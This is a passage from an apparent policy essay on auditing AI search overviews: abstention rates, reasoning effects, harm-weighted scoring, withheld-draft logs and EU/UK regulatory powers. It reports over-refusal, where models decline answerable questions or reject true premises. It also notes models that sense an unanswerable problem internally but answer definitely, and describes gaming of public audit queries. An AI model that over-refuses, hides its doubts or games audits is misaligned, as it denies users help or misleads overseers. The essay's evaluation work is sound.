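One search greatly improved both accuracy and correct abstention. Further searches raised accuracy by less than 1 point and reduced correct abstention by 10 points. In one case, a model rightly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Google's query fan-out also runs several related searches, so it could have the same weakness. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra searches or just the extra text caused the drop, since giving models ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention.

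Neither larger nor newer models were better at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Training a model specifically to abstain did help, but it could also make the model skip answerable questions. One small model with this training correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

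Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution without stating it in their output.

Those results come from older models, and the newer evidence is mixed. Thakur and colleagues could compare 13 models with and without reasoning. When the models had no retrieved pages, reasoning made 8 of them worse at abstaining and none better. With pages, the effect varied from model to model. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that didn't exist. With more reasoning, the share it correctly left alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference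 that could be due to chance, and changing the instructions helped more.

*IRB* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning did much better than the older GPT-4.1 on questions with false premises in three of four settings. The two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Models of early 2026 still did worse on questions with false premises than on ordinary ones. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), a test on quantum computing, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% on open-ended questions and 64.9% on those with a false premise.

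For overviews, the results with retrieved pages are the most relevant, and they don't support a general claim that reasoning harms abstention. A company has to test its own model with its own search system.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

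Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores only 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, as in the overview example, Carbon would score about +18 and Fable about −130. Without further filtering, Carbon would therefore be a much better choice for an overview, even though Fable gets more questions right, but a good external gate could change that.

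### What existing tests leave out

All these tests are designed for a user who asked a question and is waiting for the reply. The scores don't depend on whether a reader who gets no answer still has a page of links, or on whether a definite answer is about a film or a drug.

Most also treat answerability as a property of the question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the answerable and unanswerable categories stay the same for every model, although different models can answer different questions. The year a small museum opened is answerable, but a model whose only source is one unreliable page should still leave the year out.

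In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), two Gemini models had almost identical accuracy, but their rates of answering unanswerable questions differed by 42 percentage points. The format of a test also changes the result. Adding a "none of these" option made all eleven models answer fewer unanswerable questions, and made ten of them decline more answerable ones. A search box offers no such option, so a multiple-choice test may make a system look more likely to stay silent than it would be in use.

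Invented questions can be too easy to recognise as unanswerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a signal inside the models separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on one benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUROC fell to about 0.7 on false-premise questions that people had asked on Reddit.

### Choosing the queries

A test for unrequested answers should start with a random sample of real searches, including keywords, names and single words such as "forget". Only a search company can draw such a sample. Trending searches are a poor substitute. Hu and colleagues found overviews on 84% of their questions about baby care and pregnancy, but these subjects make up only 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of Google trends. They instead used a public collection of 10 million Bing queries, which excludes infrequent queries to protect privacy and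 so would probably leave out a question about eating rocks.

Tests should include each kind of question about as often as real users ask it, because a check that works well on rare questions can spoil the answers to common ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 real chatbot questions and found that about 13% had a false premise, whereas some tests contain only such questions. In their test of premise checking on cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

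Suppose a system with those rates receives 1,000 questions, each with one premise to check, and 130 of the premises are false. It would catch 125 of the false premises and wrongly reject about 600 true ones. When false premises appeared in their natural proportion, simply answering the question scored better than any of the methods that looked for false premises. That comparison treats the two errors as equally bad, but confirming a false belief about cancer treatment could do much more harm than needlessly questioning a true one.

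A random sample also contains too few high-stakes searches. If one search in a hundred is high-stakes, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten. The testers could add 1,000 more high-stakes searches, score everyday and high-stakes searches separately, and combine the averages in their natural proportions. If everyday searches average +0.4 and high-stakes ones average −20, the combined score is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 20, or about +0.2. The company should publish both averages, because the positive combined score hides a very bad result on the searches that matter most.

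The extra searches should also include data voids, false premises, planted claims and accusations against named people, because these have caused some of the worst documented failures.

### Scoring harm, omissions and silence

Testers should weight each error, including omissions, by the harm it could do, and set the weights before they see any answers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the errors that could do severe harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from wrong statements, and omissions did more harm on average in all six models tested.

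Testers could catch omissions by using the same lists of required warnings that a system needs for checking its drafts. Leaving a required warning out of an overview would count as a serious error.

In this invented example, two systems use the same model on the same 1,000 searches and differ only in which drafts they show. A right answer gains 1 point, a minor error loses 2 and a serious error loses 98.

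| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews shown | 600 | 400 |
| Right answers shown | 570 | 380 |
| Accuracy of shown overviews | 95% | 95% |
| Minor errors | 29 | 15 |
| Serious errors | 1 | 5 |
| Right drafts withheld | 120 | 310 |
| **Score** | **+414** | **−140** |

Systems A and B are equally accurate, and System B gives fewer wrong answers, 20 to System A's 30. But System B does more harm than showing no overviews at all, because it is silent on easy questions and answers several dangerous ones. An audit that measured only accuracy or the number of wrong answers would not detect this harm.

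Testers don't need to add a penalty for the withheld drafts here, since System B has already lost the points it would have earned by showing them. They should still report those drafts separately, to show how much the system could gain by choosing better which drafts to show. For a chatbot, testers should also subtract a penalty for each unnecessary refusal.

### Testing hedges on readers

Testers can't judge a hedge from its wording alone, so they should randomly assign readers to different versions of the same overview and ask them to make a decision, such as whether to take two medicines together or whether to throw away leftover rice. Some of the overviews should be wrong. The main result would be the share of good decisions, weighted by harm, with readers' confidence and the time they took as secondary results.

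A test needs to compare at least four versions: the plain overview, the overview with hedges, the overview with the doubtful claims removed, and the links alone. Hedging a doubtful claim may work better than stating it plainly but still be worse than removing it.

A fifth version could put the same number of hedges on randomly chosen claims. If readers decide just as well with the random hedges, the real ones aren't helping them find the mistakes and may only be making them more cautious. Readers should also have working links, so that the test can measure whether a hedge prompts them to check.

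### The same query as an overview and as a chat

The testers should submit each query to both products and compare what the system does. If it shows the same draft for "forget" in both, it probably isn't accounting for the difference between the products.

A second step would compare people who see the same answer automatically above the links, behind a button in the same place, or in a chat they chose to open. The first two groups differ only in whether people have to ask for the answer, so testers could assign people to them at random. They should count everyone in the button group, including those who never press it, because people who press it may differ from those who don't. The chat group is harder to compare because people who choose a chatbot also differ from other searchers, but its results would still help testers decide what values to assign to right answers, wrong answers and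 refusals in the chatbot itself.

### What only the company can supply

Auditors can run much of this test with their own searches and recruited readers, but they need three things from the company.

The most important record is a log of withheld drafts, with the system's confidence in each and its reason for staying silent. If the system often decides from the query alone, there may be no draft to log. The company would then have to generate drafts for a random sample of those searches without showing them to users. People could grade these alongside the drafts that users did see. This would show, for example, whether Google, which rarely shows overviews on politics, is withholding mostly bad answers or mostly good ones.

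Auditors also need the company to withhold overviews at random, showing only the links on a small share of searches that would normally get one. Agarwal and Sen did this with a browser extension and about a thousand volunteers, too few to study rare subjects. One in every 10,000 Google searches would be about 57,000 searches an hour. The company could ask some of those searchers what they concluded and compare their answers with those of people who saw the overview. It shouldn't do the reverse and show low-confidence drafts about drugs to unsuspecting patients, because graders can judge those drafts without putting anyone at risk.

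Finally, auditors need the confidence threshold for each topic, because the error rate alone doesn't show whether the threshold is too low or the confidence estimates are too high. Suppose 10% of overviews about drug doses are wrong. The company may have set the threshold at 90% and have accurate confidence estimates, so it should raise the threshold. Or it may have set the threshold at 99% and have estimates that are far too high, so it needs better estimates.

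### The case against publishing thresholds

Manipulation is the most serious objection to publishing thresholds. If a system is publicly known to show a claim only when three independent pages support it, a scammer will build three pages that look independent. The rules for counting sources and detecting copies would help scammers most. A bare figure such as 90% would help them less, but they could still use it to judge how close a planted claim was to appearing.

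A company may also adjust its thresholds whenever it updates the model or notices an attack, so a published figure could be out of date within weeks. And the figure may mean little to outsiders who don't know how well calibrated the model's scores are.

These are good reasons to keep the exact rules confidential, but they don't apply to performance results. For each topic, a company could publish coverage, error rates and the share of good drafts withheld, along with the dates and system version. These measures also keep the same meaning when the threshold changes.

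Vetted auditors could examine the thresholds and logs under a duty of confidentiality, run test queries that the company hadn't seen, and publish the results without the details a scammer could use. The company shouldn't choose its own auditor, since an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

If auditors kept some queries secret, they could compare scores on the secret and public queries to see whether a company had tuned its system to the public ones. Artificial Analysis does this with its own questions and found almost the same scores on both sets across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. A company has more to gain from gaming an official audit, so auditors should still replace the queries regularly.

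Withheld drafts also raise a privacy problem, because people type symptoms and names into search boxes. Auditors could work on the company's own computers and take away only totals and queries that identify nobody.

### What EU and UK regulators can require

Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have both targeted AI Overviews directly. Both regulators already have legal powers they could use to obtain much of this evidence.

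In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess systemic risks, such as risks to public health, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and to keep documents. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks.

That comes close to the access auditors need, but the company can ask for changes to a researcher's request if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would expose trade secrets. Google could raise either objection to a request for withheld drafts. The Act also sets no accuracy standard for AI answers, and an error about a film's running time is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Researchers studying health overviews would have a much stronger claim to the data.

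The UK can order experiments more directly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status", and it gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The CMA can then require the company to generate or keep information, perform a specified test, or change how a service works for some users. On its face, this power covers background drafts and randomised withholding.

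However, the CMA can use these powers only for its work on digital markets, which concerns competition and fair treatment of users and businesses. It could reasonably argue that users can't judge a search engine whose mistakes and silences are hidden from them. Setting a confidence threshold for medical answers would be harder to justify, because that is closer to a health regulator's job.
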